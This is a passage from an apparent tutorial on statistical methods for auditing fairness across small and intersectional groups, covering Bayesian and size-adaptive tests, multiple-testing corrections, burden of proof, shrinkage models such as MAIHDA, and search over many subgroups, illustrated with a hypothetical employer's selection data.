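The standard error formula is unreliable in very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Adult census data, where a model predicts who has a high income. One group consists of two girls under 18 whose race is recorded as "Other", and the model predicts a high income for neither. Their rate is zero, so the formula multiplies 0 by 1 and adds nothing for the group's uncertainty. The resulting 95% interval for the gap runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a group of two.

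Bootstrapping, a common alternative that repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, gives the same interval. When a group has only two people and both have the same prediction, every new sample has that prediction for both people too.

The procedure that Ferrara and colleagues propose, Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing, switches between two tests:

1. The auditor counts the people selected and not selected in the group, and the people selected and not selected among everyone else.
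2. If the smallest of these four counts is at least 30, the auditor uses the large-sample interval described above, known as a Wald interval.
3. If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian test, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the rates, called a prior. The default prior amounts to adding one imaginary person to each of the four counts. A computer draws many sets of rates that fit the adjusted counts, calculates the gap for each set, and keeps the middle 95% of the gaps.
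4. In either case, the auditor reports a violation of statistical parity if the interval excludes zero.

The threshold of 30 applies to the smallest count, not the group size, so a group of 1,000 people with 20 selections would get the Bayesian test. In the full table, the smallest count is the 30 Black women selected, which is just enough for the large-sample test. In the smaller version it is 3, and the Bayesian interval runs from a rate about 40 points lower for Black women to one about 14 points higher, which again includes zero. For the two girls in the Adult data, the interval becomes −19.0 to 48.8 points, which better reflects how little information two people provide.

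Ferrara and colleagues chose 30 because it is a common rule of thumb, then checked it on Adult by counting violations across all groups and 20 random splits of the data. They found 1,159 violations with a switch at 1, and 1,097 with a switch at either 30 or 1,000. At 1,000, few groups would qualify for the large-sample test. An auditor could therefore use the Bayesian test throughout and probably reach the same conclusions, though this would take a little more computing time.

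The choice of prior matters most for the smallest groups. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the default prior with a weak one based on the model's training data, the interval for the two girls narrowed from 68 points to about 25. For the 1,522 Black people in the same test data, the choice of prior moved the ends of the interval by only about a point. An auditor should report the prior and, for a group of two, expect readers to disagree about it.

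Ferrara and colleagues used the COMPAS and Adult datasets to compare their procedure with a fixed rule that reports any gap above 10 points. They trained a standard model on each of the 20 splits and tested groups defined by race, age and sex, alone and in combination. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule reported a violation in roughly half the splits, while their procedure never did. The fixed rule's result for that group depended on which people happened to be in the test data.

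The disagreement also ran the other way for one large Adult group. Its gap was within 10 points but the interval excluded zero, so only the size-adaptive test reported a violation. Ferrara and colleagues present this as a success, but whether it is one depends on the auditor's purpose. In a large enough group, a test against zero will detect a gap too small to matter. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap alongside the test result.

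They also calculated Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted score for each group, but no single cut-off separated the groups with significant gaps from the rest.

### The smallest gap an audit can detect

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculate how many members of a group the system must reject for their test to indicate that the group is at a disadvantage. For a group of ten, that number depends on how many people the system rejects overall.

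| Share of everyone rejected | Rejections needed in a group of ten |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |

If the system rejects 90% of everyone, ten rejections out of ten in a group are not enough to show a real gap, because most people are rejected anyway. The group must have at least 35 people, and the system must reject all of them. If each of 35 people had a 10% chance of selection, all 35 would be rejected about 2.5% of the time, which is the most that a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction. An audit of selection rates therefore could not detect the gap in a group of 20, even if its members had no realistic chance of selection.

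A test can also miss a gap that is large enough to detect in principle. Suppose the true selection rate is 30% for Black women and 50% for everyone else. If the test detects a gap only when at least nine of ten Black women are rejected, it would detect this one 15% of the time and miss it in 85% of audits. That 15% chance of detecting a true gap is called the test's power, and statisticians often aim for 80%.

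The next table shows the approximate gap that a test at the 5% significance level detects with 80% power, assuming selection rates near 50% and a much larger comparison group.

| People in the group | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 26 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 300 | 8 |
| 785 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 |

An auditor needs four times as many people to detect a gap half as large. True positive rates include only the people who merit the favourable decision, so a group of 300 in which a tenth merit it provides a sample of only 30.

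Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested how much group size affects an audit's findings. They built artificial patient data for 16 diseases, with 15 attributes such as race, income and insurance status, so that they knew the true disparities. For each attribute, they counted the diseases in which its gap was statistically significant. The correlation between this count and the size of the gap was 0.56. When they divided each gap by the smallest gap the data could detect for that attribute, the correlation rose to 0.78. The list of significant disparities therefore partly reflected which attributes had enough patients for a gap to be detected. The exact figures may not apply to real hospitals because the data are artificial, but the smallest detectable gap depends on group size in any audit.

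Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the output looks the same in each case. An auditor can remove much of this ambiguity by publishing, before running the tests, the smallest gap they could expect to detect for each group. Readers could easily mistake "no significant gap" for proof of fairness, but they are much less likely to do so if the report says "no significant gap among 30 people, where we could expect to detect only gaps of 26 points or more".

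### The significant-excess score

A yes-or-no significance test treats a gap that is barely significant the same as a very large one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score, the significant excess, that combines the size of a gap with the evidence for it. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. It has the same units as the gap, and it cannot rise when the interval widens around the same estimate.

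For Black women in the full table, the measured gap is 18.9 points and the interval is 9.3 to 28.4 points, so the significant excess is 9.3 points. In the smaller version, the measured gap is the same but the significant excess is zero. If the employer had 10,000 applicants and the same selection rates, the measured gap would still be 18.9 points and the significant excess would be 15.9.

The score is therefore a cautious lower estimate of the disparity, and a poor basis for comparing employers. A company with few records scores better than one with many, even if both treat people identically. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can have a score of zero. In its results on German Credit, an ordinary model had on average 0.3 significant gaps in true positive rates among 31 groups, but the test data contained only 500 people, so the low figure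 is weak evidence that the model is fair. On Adult, with more than 40,000 people in the test data, the average was 61 significant gaps among 221 groups.

The paper summarizes a whole system by averaging the score over all the groups. Of the employer's four combinations of race and sex, only Black women have a positive score, so the average is 2.3 points. Adding the four single-attribute groups lowers it to 1.5 points, because women and men score zero and Black and white applicants score only 1.2 points each. An auditor who uses the average should decide in advance which groups to include, and should also publish each group's score.

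The score also uses a 95% interval for each group without adjusting for the number of groups, so in a long list, some groups will have positive scores by chance. The paper does adjust when it counts significant gaps. It mainly uses the score to train models to reduce disparities, where a few false positives may matter less than in a published audit.

### How dividing people into more groups creates gaps

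If a system's true selection rate is 50% for everyone and an auditor compares 50 groups of 30 people, each group's observed rate has a standard error of 9.1 points. The highest and lowest of the 50 rates will differ on average by about 4.5 standard errors, or about 41 points. Typically they would be near 70% and 30%, a ratio of about 0.4, even though the system treats every group the same.

If the auditor divided the same 1,500 people into four groups of 375, the expected gap would be only about 5 points. A finer breakdown can therefore make the worst gap eight times as large even if the system has not changed. This affects the largest difference, the worst ratio and differential fairness.

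*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six summaries of disparity across groups, including the largest difference and the largest ratio. All six overstated the true disparities in simulations. Lum and colleagues warn that this can mislead an auditor who compares attributes. A model might appear less fair by language than by age only because the data contain more languages (40) than age bands (15). A developer might then make the model worse for everyone to remove a disparity that did not exist.

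They recommend measuring the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The auditor can estimate the average squared standard error from the data and subtract it from the measured variance, setting any negative result to zero. In the example with 50 groups, the measured variance should be about 0.0083 and the average squared standard error is about the same, so the corrected variance is close to zero, as it should be.

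For the employer's four groups in the full table, the measured variance is 0.0088 and the correction is 0.0013, which leaves 0.0075. Taking the square root gives a standard deviation between groups of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 9.4 before the correction. Suppose the smaller version has 20 of 40 white men, 17 of 35 white women, 7 of 15 Black men and 3 of 10 Black women selected. The measured variance is almost the same, at 0.0087, but the correction is larger, at 0.0127, so the corrected variance is set to zero. In an audit this small, chance alone could produce this much variation.

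An auditor will usually also want an interval for the variance, but bootstrapping adds more noise. The original sample already differs from the truth by chance, and each bootstrap sample differs from the original by chance again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap estimate. They tested this double correction on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. When every group had the same true rate, the uncorrected and singly corrected 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while the doubly corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When the true rates differed, coverage was 93% to 95% with the double correction and at most 68% without it.

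One analysis of the Adult dataset compared 40 combinations of race and age. The uncorrected interval for the variance in true positive rates excluded zero, which would have suggested a clear disparity, but the doubly corrected interval included zero. The smallest age band made up only 0.1% of the test data, so a few very noisy rates had a large influence on the uncorrected result.

The variance is useful for checking whether rates vary at all across a long list of groups. It does not show which group is worse off, and a serious problem affecting one of 50 groups has little effect on it. Adding many tiny groups can also make the estimate so uncertain that a clear gap between two large groups is no longer detectable. To answer a question about Black women in particular, the auditor still needs to test that group.

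### Correcting for the number of tests

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely, just as comparing many groups tends to make the largest observed gap bigger by chance. If an auditor runs 50 independent tests at the 5% level on a system with no true gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the average number of false alarms is 2.5.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 groups, a p-value has to be below 0.05/50 = 0.001. This keeps the probability of at least one false alarm to at most 5%. The gap for Black women in the full table has a p-value of about 0.0001, so it would remain significant with more than 400 groups. The guarantee holds however much the groups overlap, although Himmelreich and colleagues say that overlapping groups, such as all women and Black women,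 need more care. Overlap makes the correction stricter than necessary, because tests on overlapping groups tend to produce false alarms together.

The Bonferroni correction makes real gaps harder to detect in small groups. To detect a 5-point gap with 80% power, an auditor needs about 785 people in a group for a single test, and about 1,700 in each group when testing 50 groups. The correction should count every comparison the auditor ran, including any left out of the final report.

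Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than trying to avoid any false alarm, because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to fairness audits. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a cut-off of (*k*/*m*) × α, where α is the permitted false discovery rate. The auditor then finds the largest *k* for which the p-value is no higher than its cut-off and flags the groups with the *k* smallest p-values.

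Suppose an auditor tests ten groups with α at 5%, and five of the p-values are above 0.2. These are the other five.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |

Without correction, the auditor would flag all five groups. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four, and Bonferroni, with its single cut-off of 0.005, flags only the first. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that if no group has a true gap, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of flagging at least one group. Benjamini–Hochberg becomes more lenient than Bonferroni only when there are several strong results.

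Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, match the correction to the purpose of the audit. When flagging groups that may have a problem, they control the false discovery rate, because a false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation. They control the probability of any error at all when certifying that the system performs adequately for particular groups, since a mistake there leaves people exposed to harm that nobody is looking for.

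They applied the first method to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants. The paper's text describes 48 combinations of race, sex and age, though a figure caption gives 58. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk, was more than 5 percentage points above average. This tolerance avoids flagging trivial gaps in large groups. With the false discovery rate held to 10%, they flagged younger African-American defendants, but also nearly every other group under 25. The well-known racial disparity was concentrated among the young, and an audit of race alone would have missed the high false positive rates among young defendants of other races.

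For certificates, Cherian and Candès calculate bounds that hold for every group at once. The method works roughly as follows:

1. A computer draws a new sample from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates every group's gap.
2. It finds how far each gap has moved from its original value, adjusts for the size of the group, and records the largest movement across all the groups.
3. It repeats this several hundred times and finds the level that the largest movement stays below in, say, 95% of samples.
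4. It converts that level back into a margin for each group, wider for small groups and narrower for large ones.

Each new sample includes all the groups, so the method, unlike the Bonferroni correction, accounts for their overlap. The auditor can look at the results before choosing which groups to discuss, because the bounds already cover the whole list.

Cherian and Candès used this approach to check the defence of COMPAS by its developer, Northpointe, that a high-risk label was equally informative for Black and white defendants. For every combination of race, sex and age, they calculated bounds on the share of defendants labelled high-risk who reoffended. The results supported parity for several, but not all, African-American groups.

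The guarantee is exact only as the sample becomes large. In one simulation, bounds that should have held 90% of the time held in 81% to 84% of trials with 100 or 200 people, and in about 88% with 1,600. Groups that make up less than 1% of the data also get especially wide margins under the recommended settings. These bounds therefore suit large audits with many overlapping groups, but they cannot make up for the lack of data on the ten Black women in the smaller example. Shrinkage, which draws on results for other groups, can narrow the range, but only by adding assumptions.

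### Who has to prove what

The usual significance test presumes that the system is fair unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this presumption to a legal burden of proof. The burden falls on the auditor or regulator if the test presumes compliance, and on the company if it presumes non-compliance.

Himmelreich and colleagues turn the two presumptions into an optimist's test and a pessimist's test. Both ask whether every group reaches a minimum rate *c*, such as a minimum accuracy or selection rate. For a group of size n with a measured rate m, they calculate

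m ± 1.64 × √( m(1 − m)/n )

The optimist declares the system unfair only if the upper end of this range is below *c* for some group. The pessimist declares it fair only if the lower end is above *c* for every group. A system can therefore pass the optimist's test and fail the pessimist's on the same evidence.

Suppose the auditor requires a selection rate of at least 40% for every group. In the full table, the upper end of the range for Black women is 38%, so even the optimist finds the employer unfair. Removing 900 records, which leaves a tenth of the data with the same selection rates, widens the range to 6% to 54%. The optimist now passes the employer, while the pessimist fails it in both cases.

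The optimist's test, as Himmelreich and colleagues recognize, gives a company a reason to "look the other way" instead of collecting data, while the pessimist's test gives it a reason to collect more. But the pessimist's formula has the same flaw as the large-sample test. If the employer selected all ten people in a group, the standard error would be zero and the lower end of the range would be 100%. The Bayesian method with a flat prior gives a lower limit of about 76%, which is a safer basis for saying that a group is doing well.

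*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends a related approach, equivalence testing, in which a company must show that its gap lies within a range the regulator accepts. The company passes if the interval lies wholly inside the range and fails if it lies wholly outside. If the interval straddles the edge, the verdict is "Insufficient Information" and the auditor collects more data. The paper argues that the company should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system. It also points out that an ordinary test can never confirm that a company complies, only fail to find a violation.

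With a tolerance of 5 points either way, the employer fails for Black women in the full table. The 90% interval, the usual choice for an equivalence test at the 5% level, is about 11 to 27 points, entirely outside that tolerance. With a tenth of the data, the verdict would be "insufficient information", whereas an ordinary test would find no significant gap.

The employer would not pass for any of the other three groups either, even with all 1,000 applicants. White women's selection rate is only 1.5 points above everyone else's, but the interval for that gap runs from about −4 to 7 points. The interval for white men runs from about zero to 10, and for Black men from about −6 to 8. For the employer to have an 80% chance of passing for a group with no true gap, an auditor would need roughly 860 people in that group and a much larger comparison group.

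Few employers have enough applicants in every intersectional group to prove that gaps are within 5 points, so a regulator that demanded such proof would leave most of them without a verdict for years. A wider tolerance would allow verdicts on more groups but permit larger gaps. Pooling several years of decisions would help if the system had not changed in the meantime. Otherwise, the auditor can publish the interval and mark the group as unresolved, so that a lack of data at least doesn't count as a pass.

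## Estimating small groups with help from larger ones

If an employer selected 3 of 10 Black women, the 30% selection rate is not very reliable because the group is so small. But the data also include 90 other applicants, and the employer's treatment of white women and Black men is some evidence of how it treats Black women. Shrinkage uses that evidence by moving a small group's noisy rate towards a value predicted from other groups.

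In the full table of 1,000 applicants, the additive prediction for Black women is 46%, which is white men's 50% less 2 points each for race and sex. (Rounding the counts in the version with 100 applicants would make this about 45%.) The auditor then treats the prediction as if it came from some number of imaginary applicants. With a weight of 20 people, the prediction contributes 20 × 46% = 9.2 selections:

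(3 + 9.2) ÷ (10 + 20) = 41%

(30 + 9.2) ÷ (100 + 20) = 33%

Black women's own results get a third of the weight in the estimate when there are 10 of them and five-sixths when there are 100, so with 100 the estimate stays close to the observed 30%. The Bayesian test in Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing also adds imaginary people by default, but it doesn't use other groups' rates.

The weight of 20 is an assumption about how far groups usually depart from their predictions. If a typical departure is τ, the prediction deserves a weight of about

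p(1 − p) / τ²

people, where *p* is the predicted rate. A weight of 20 corresponds to typical departures of 11 percentage points. An auditor who expected departures of only 5 points would use a weight of about 100 and estimate Black women's rate at 45%. With dozens of groups, a computer can estimate τ from the data. A table with two races and two sexes contains only one departure from additivity, so the auditor has to assume a value.

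### Interactions depend on the scale

The interaction for Black women is 30 − 46 = −16 percentage points. The auditor could also use ratios. White women and Black men each have 0.96 times white men's rate, so the predicted rate for Black women is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92 times white men's rate, which is again 46%. The observed ratio is 0.60, about two-thirds of the predicted ratio, so the interaction is large on both scales.

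The scales can disagree when the single-attribute effects are larger, as in this invented example.

| Group | Selection rate |
|---|---|
| White men | 60% |
| White women | 40% |
| Black men | 30% |
| Black women | 20% |

Adding the differences predicts a rate of 60 − 20 − 30 = 10% for Black women, so their actual rate of 20% is 10 points better than predicted. Multiplying the ratios predicts 60% × 2/3 × 1/2 = 20%, which matches the actual rate, so there is no interaction on this scale. If their actual rate were 15%, they would be doing better than the additive prediction and worse than the multiplicative one.

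Differences show how many people a gap affects, while the four-fifths rule uses ratios. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds effects on the logarithm of the odds, and here it would predict 16%. An auditor should choose the scale before seeing the results and name it in the report. The absence of an interaction also does not mean the treatment is fair, since the employer in this example selects Black women at a third of the rate for white men.

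### Models for auditing AI systems

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, use shrinkage to estimate their differential fairness score. Their preferred model, hierarchical logistic regression, predicts each group's log-odds by adding up the effects of its attributes, then adjusts that prediction as far as the group's own data support. The model uses data from all the groups to estimate how large these adjustments typically are.

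The table shows the average error in the scores from several models tested on 1% of the Adult and COMPAS data, relative to estimates from the full data.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Raw rates with a small constant added to each count | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression without interactions | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Bayesian hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |
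| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

The hierarchical model cut the error by 84% on Adult and 27% on COMPAS. But adding a constant gave most of that improvement on Adult, and the model that allowed no interactions did best on COMPAS. The neural network was worse than the raw rates on both datasets, so a sophisticated model does not guarantee a better estimate. Even an error of 0.34 is larger than 0.22, the score that corresponds to the four-fifths threshold. The comparison also lacked true values, because the full-data reference was the median of all the models' estimates.

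In a separate test on partly synthetic data, Foulds and colleagues knew the true values, and the hierarchical model and an average of several models came closest to them overall. A Bayesian model generates many plausible sets of rates. An auditor can average the rates and calculate one score, or calculate a score for each set and take the median. In this test, the median was sometimes far from the true score, probably because each set contains some group with an extreme rate by chance, and the score depends only on the extremes.

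Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, developed a method that works for almost any measure, including error rates. It has four steps:

1. The auditor calculates the raw result for every intersectional group.
2. A regression predicts these results from each attribute, from each full combination of attributes, and from other relevant facts, such as the group's average number of hospital visits. Larger groups count for more.
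3. A penalty discourages the regression from using many of these predictors. With no penalty, the estimates equal the raw results, and with a very large one, every group gets the same estimate.
4. The computer chooses the penalty that best predicts results for people left out of the calculation.

Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on a model that refers diabetes patients for extra care after they leave hospital. They calculated true values from the full data of 73,988 admissions, then drew samples of 5,000. Race, age and sex defined 32 groups, almost half of which had fewer than 25 people in a sample. Across six measures, structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw results, especially for small groups. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two much older and simpler shrinkage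 formulas were about as accurate, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) study systems that produce a score, and they model the scores themselves. They estimate how scores vary with a person's group, true outcome and other characteristics. They then use the fitted model to simulate many new scores and calculate error rates from those, so they can get several measures from one model.

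They simulated heart-risk predictions for five million people and tried to recover each group's results from a sample of 10,000. In all six versions of the simulation, at least one of their models was more accurate than the raw results. But when the scores contained interactions between attributes, a model that only added each attribute's separate effect had a much larger error than the raw results in estimating how well the scores ranked people by risk. Its estimates were wrong even for some of the larger groups. A model that allowed interactions between pairs of attributes avoided this problem, but was less accurate than the additive model when there were no interactions.

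Miller and colleagues also found gains on real hospital readmission data, mostly in the smallest groups. When Herlihy and colleagues tried the method on their diabetes data, its intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. Their version had no term for the full combination of race, age and sex, which may explain part of the difference from structured regression.

Estimates that share data also tend to have correlated errors. Miller and colleagues warn that this complicates comparisons between groups, so an auditor should calculate the uncertainty of a gap between two groups directly from the model, not from the groups' separate intervals.

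### MAIHDA and the dispute over its interactions

Epidemiologists use a similar method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). It treats people as members of intersectional groups, much as education researchers treat pupils as members of schools. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it on simulated blood-sugar results for 33,000 people in 384 groups defined by sex, race, education, income and age. Thirty-seven of the groups have fewer than ten members.

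The researcher fits two models. One leaves out the attributes and shrinks every group towards a single average. In the example, the raw group averages range from 23.5 to 53.8, and the shrunken ones from 34.2 to 48.1. The other adds an effect for each attribute and shrinks each group towards its own additive prediction. Comparing the two models shows how much of the variation between groups is additive (91% in the example) and how much is interaction between attributes (9%).

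Evans and colleagues recommend the additive model for estimating group results because its predictions are likely to be more accurate. Using a single average instead would make a group with two large disadvantages look too much like everyone else. In *The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy*, Leckie, Bell and colleagues (2025) describe several simulation studies in which the additive model beat raw averages, with the largest gains in small groups. One study generated its data from the MAIHDA model, which gave the method an advantage.

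In MAIHDA, a group's departure from its additive prediction is its interaction. Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) dispute this interpretation in *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA*. Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020) describe the objection in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*: MAIHDA's additive effects treat all groups as if they were the same size, so they do not describe the real population, and departures from them have no clear meaning. Evans, Leckie and Merlo reply that MAIHDA gives more weight to groups with more reliable averages, and that an average dominated by the majority is a poor baseline for studying minorities.

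In the employer's full table, the size of the interaction for Black women depends on the baseline, even though the four selection rates stay the same. An auditor who starts from white men and adds the separate effects of race and gender predicts a rate of 46% for Black women, which gives an interaction of −16 points. An additive regression fitted to all four groups spreads the mismatch among them. It predicts 37% for Black women if it weights every applicant equally and 34% if it weights every group equally, so the interaction is −7 or −4 points before any shrinkage.

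Evans and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study with a baseline that reflected the real population, and the new interactions had a correlation of 0.98 with the originals. This is good evidence that the choice of baseline rarely changes which groups stand out, but weaker evidence about the size of the interactions, because two sets can be highly correlated even when every interaction in one is twice as large as in the other. An auditor should therefore publish the predicted rate next to any interaction. The baseline matters less in a table with dozens of groups, where no single group has much influence on its own prediction.

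### Bounds from single-attribute results

Molina and Loiseau, in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask what an auditor can learn about combinations from single-attribute results alone. They prove an exact answer under two conditions. The attributes must be independent of one another in the whole population, and also among people who received the same decision. For race and sex, the rate for Black women would then be

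rate for Black applicants × rate for women ÷ overall rate

For the employer, this is 40.8% × 44% ÷ 47% = 38%. The same formula gives 52% for white men. The ratio of the first estimate to the second is 0.74, which is the race ratio (0.83) times the sex ratio (0.89). On the logarithmic scale of differential fairness, the two single-attribute gaps add up to 0.30 (0.18 + 0.12).

The calculation is a useful warning because it shows that two ratios can each pass the four-fifths rule and still combine into one that fails. But its conditions do not hold here, and the true ratio is 0.60. Women are 46% of the white applicants selected and only 29% of the Black applicants selected.

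Molina and Loiseau say that the conditions are almost never met. For a yes-or-no decision and two attributes with two values each, they are so strict that the exact result has little practical use. The formula must hold for both selections and rejections. For selections, Black women's rate times white men's rate must equal white women's rate times Black men's rate. Applying the same requirement to rejection rates means that the two pairs of selection rates must also have the same sum. Two pairs of numbers with the same product and the same sum are identical, so either race or sex must make no difference to selection. If both make a difference, the formula is only an approximation.

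Molina and Loiseau therefore add a margin for dependence between the attributes. They imagine choosing a decision at random, then drawing two people at random from those who received it, and comparing their groups' rates for that decision. In at least a share 1 − δ of these comparisons, the logarithm of the ratio is no larger than

sum of the single-attribute gaps + 2√2 × *s* / √δ

where *s* measures how far the data are from meeting the conditions. For the employer, *s* is about 0.21. With δ at 10%, the limit is 0.30 + 1.89 = 2.19, which allows one group's rate to be nine times another's. The true worst score is 0.51, so the bound is correct but tells the auditor almost nothing.

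The approximation without the margin did better. On 12 datasets drawn from 2.5 million US census records, each with eight protected attributes, it was reasonably close to the true score on average. But it is unreliable when interactions cancel out in the single-attribute results. In synthetic data with ten attributes and randomly generated interactions, both the single-attribute gaps and the approximation were close to zero.

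The bound can also miss a severe disparity because it covers only some comparisons. Suppose a population is divided equally among the four combinations of race and sex, and an employer selects 99% of Black men and white women but 1% of Black women and white men. Few of the people selected are Black women or white men, so 98% of the comparisons show no gap, and the employer looks almost perfectly fair by this standard despite rejecting nearly all Black women.

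It is better to assume independence only where there is too little data to measure groups directly. Molina and Loiseau propose an algorithm that merges attributes into blocks as long as each combination within a block has enough people. For example, an auditor might measure race and sex together, and assume independence only between that block and disability.

### When the interaction is what the auditor is looking for

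With ten Black women in the data, shrinkage changes the ratio of their selection rate to white men's from 0.60 to 0.81, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule. Even if the employer had selected none of the ten, their estimated selection rate would be 31%. Shrinkage gains precision by assuming that interactions are usually small or follow a regular pattern, but auditors combine attributes to find groups for which this is false. Shrinkage is also strongest in the smallest groups. NCRM's *Multilevel models to study intersectionality*, a guide from a British research-methods centre, warns that the model pulls very small groups towards their additive predictions and does not fully estimate their interactions.

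Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the raw rate for ten people is worse. The table below compares typical errors, in percentage points, when the auditor combines ten people's results with a fixed prediction of 46%, using a weight of 20.

| True rate for Black women | Error of raw rate | Error of shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (no interaction) | 16 | 5 |
| 30% | 14 | 12 |
| 20% | 13 | 18 |

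Shrinkage is more accurate on average than the raw rate unless the true interaction is more extreme than −16 points. However, the shrunken rate usually understates the disparity, while the raw rate errs in both directions. If the true rate is 30%, the shrunken estimate averages 41%. This bias may be acceptable to someone who wants the best overall picture of 384 groups, but it is a serious flaw in a test of whether one employer discriminates against Black women.

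The other main reply is that large interactions are uncommon. Leckie and colleagues report that in most MAIHDA applications, 60% to 95% of the variation between groups is additive. In a German study of reading scores, the share was 91%, and only one of 40 groups differed significantly from its prediction. This supports shrinkage for health and education outcomes, but selection software could create interactions not found in those fields. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that an average over hundreds of groups can hide one large interaction, and that a real interaction may be missed in a small group.

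An auditor can check the additive assumption by testing whether adding interactions improves the model's fit. Herlihy and colleagues did this for five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings. When they treated each recording as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and sex. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers, and when they averaged the results for each speaker, additive effects were enough. The test can also give a false positive for other reasons. In one of their partly synthetic datasets, only the number of diagnoses affected the result, yet the interaction between age and race was highly significant.

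For the employer, the interaction of −16 points has a p-value of about 0.025 with all 1,000 applicants, and about 0.5 with a tenth of them. The auditor would need about 1,600 applicants in the same proportions to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size. The test is weakest when there is little data, which is also when shrinkage has the most influence, so a non-significant result does not show that the additive prediction is safe.

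Miller and colleagues suggest checking the model's predictions instead. The auditor leaves some people out, fits the model to the rest, and sees whether it predicts those left out better than their own group's data do. If it does worse for a group, the auditor improves the model or goes back to the group's raw result. In the heart-risk simulation, this check identified the faulty additive model. But a group of ten is too small for the check to reveal much.

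For a group that small, the auditor can calculate how strong the assumption must be to change the finding. With 3 of 10 Black women selected, the employer's ratio reaches 0.80 if the 46% prediction is given the weight of 17 people, which corresponds to typical interactions of about 12 points. Many reasonable auditors would assume interactions that small or smaller, so the finding depends on the assumption. With 30 of 100 selected, the prediction would need the weight of 167 people, which assumes typical interactions of only 4 points. The auditor should publish this tipping point with the raw and shrunken rates. An experiment can provide more evidence because it does not depend on how many Black women applied.

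## Searching for disadvantaged groups that are too many to list

Some lists of groups are too long for an auditor to check one by one. Thirty two-valued attributes give about 206 trillion groups, counting those defined by only some of the attributes, and a computer that checked a million groups every second would need six and a half years. Attributes measured on a scale, such as income, make the list even longer, because the auditor can put the cut-off anywhere.

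Kearns and colleagues point out that the main obstacle is computing time, not data. If an auditor weights gaps by group size, the number of people needed in the sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, while the number of groups at least doubles with each new attribute. An auditor checking many attributes therefore needs a way to find the worst group without testing every group.

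### Turning the search into a prediction problem

The size-weighted score makes this possible because it equals a covariance, a standard measure of how two quantities vary together. Here the quantities are whether a person belongs to the group and whether the system selects them:

covariance = share of people who are in the group and selected − (share selected × share in the group)

For Black women among the employer's 1,000 applicants, this is 0.03 − 0.47 × 0.10 = −0.017. The minus sign means the employer selected fewer Black women than it would have if selection were unrelated to group membership. The absolute value, 0.017, is the size-weighted score.

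The auditor can also compute the score person by person. Each group member the employer selected adds 0.53 (1 − 0.47), and each one it rejected subtracts 0.47. For Black women, the score is 30 × 0.53 − 70 × 0.47 = −17, which matches the 17 missing selections.

To find the worst-treated group, the auditor therefore needs a rule that uses only protected attributes and picks out as many rejected people and as few selected people as possible. Ordinary classification software learns this kind of rule when it separates spam from other email. The auditor gives it the protected attributes as inputs and the decisions as the answers to predict, with a weight of 0.47 for each rejected person and 0.53 for each selected person. The software improves its rule step by step without having to list the groups.

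The weights matter most when one decision is much more common than the other. If a system rejects 95% of people, a rule that predicts rejection for everyone is 95% accurate but does not identify a disadvantaged group. With the correct weights, that rule scores zero. The same approach works for false positive rates if the auditor uses only data on people who do not merit the favourable decision.

### Why auditing is as hard as learning

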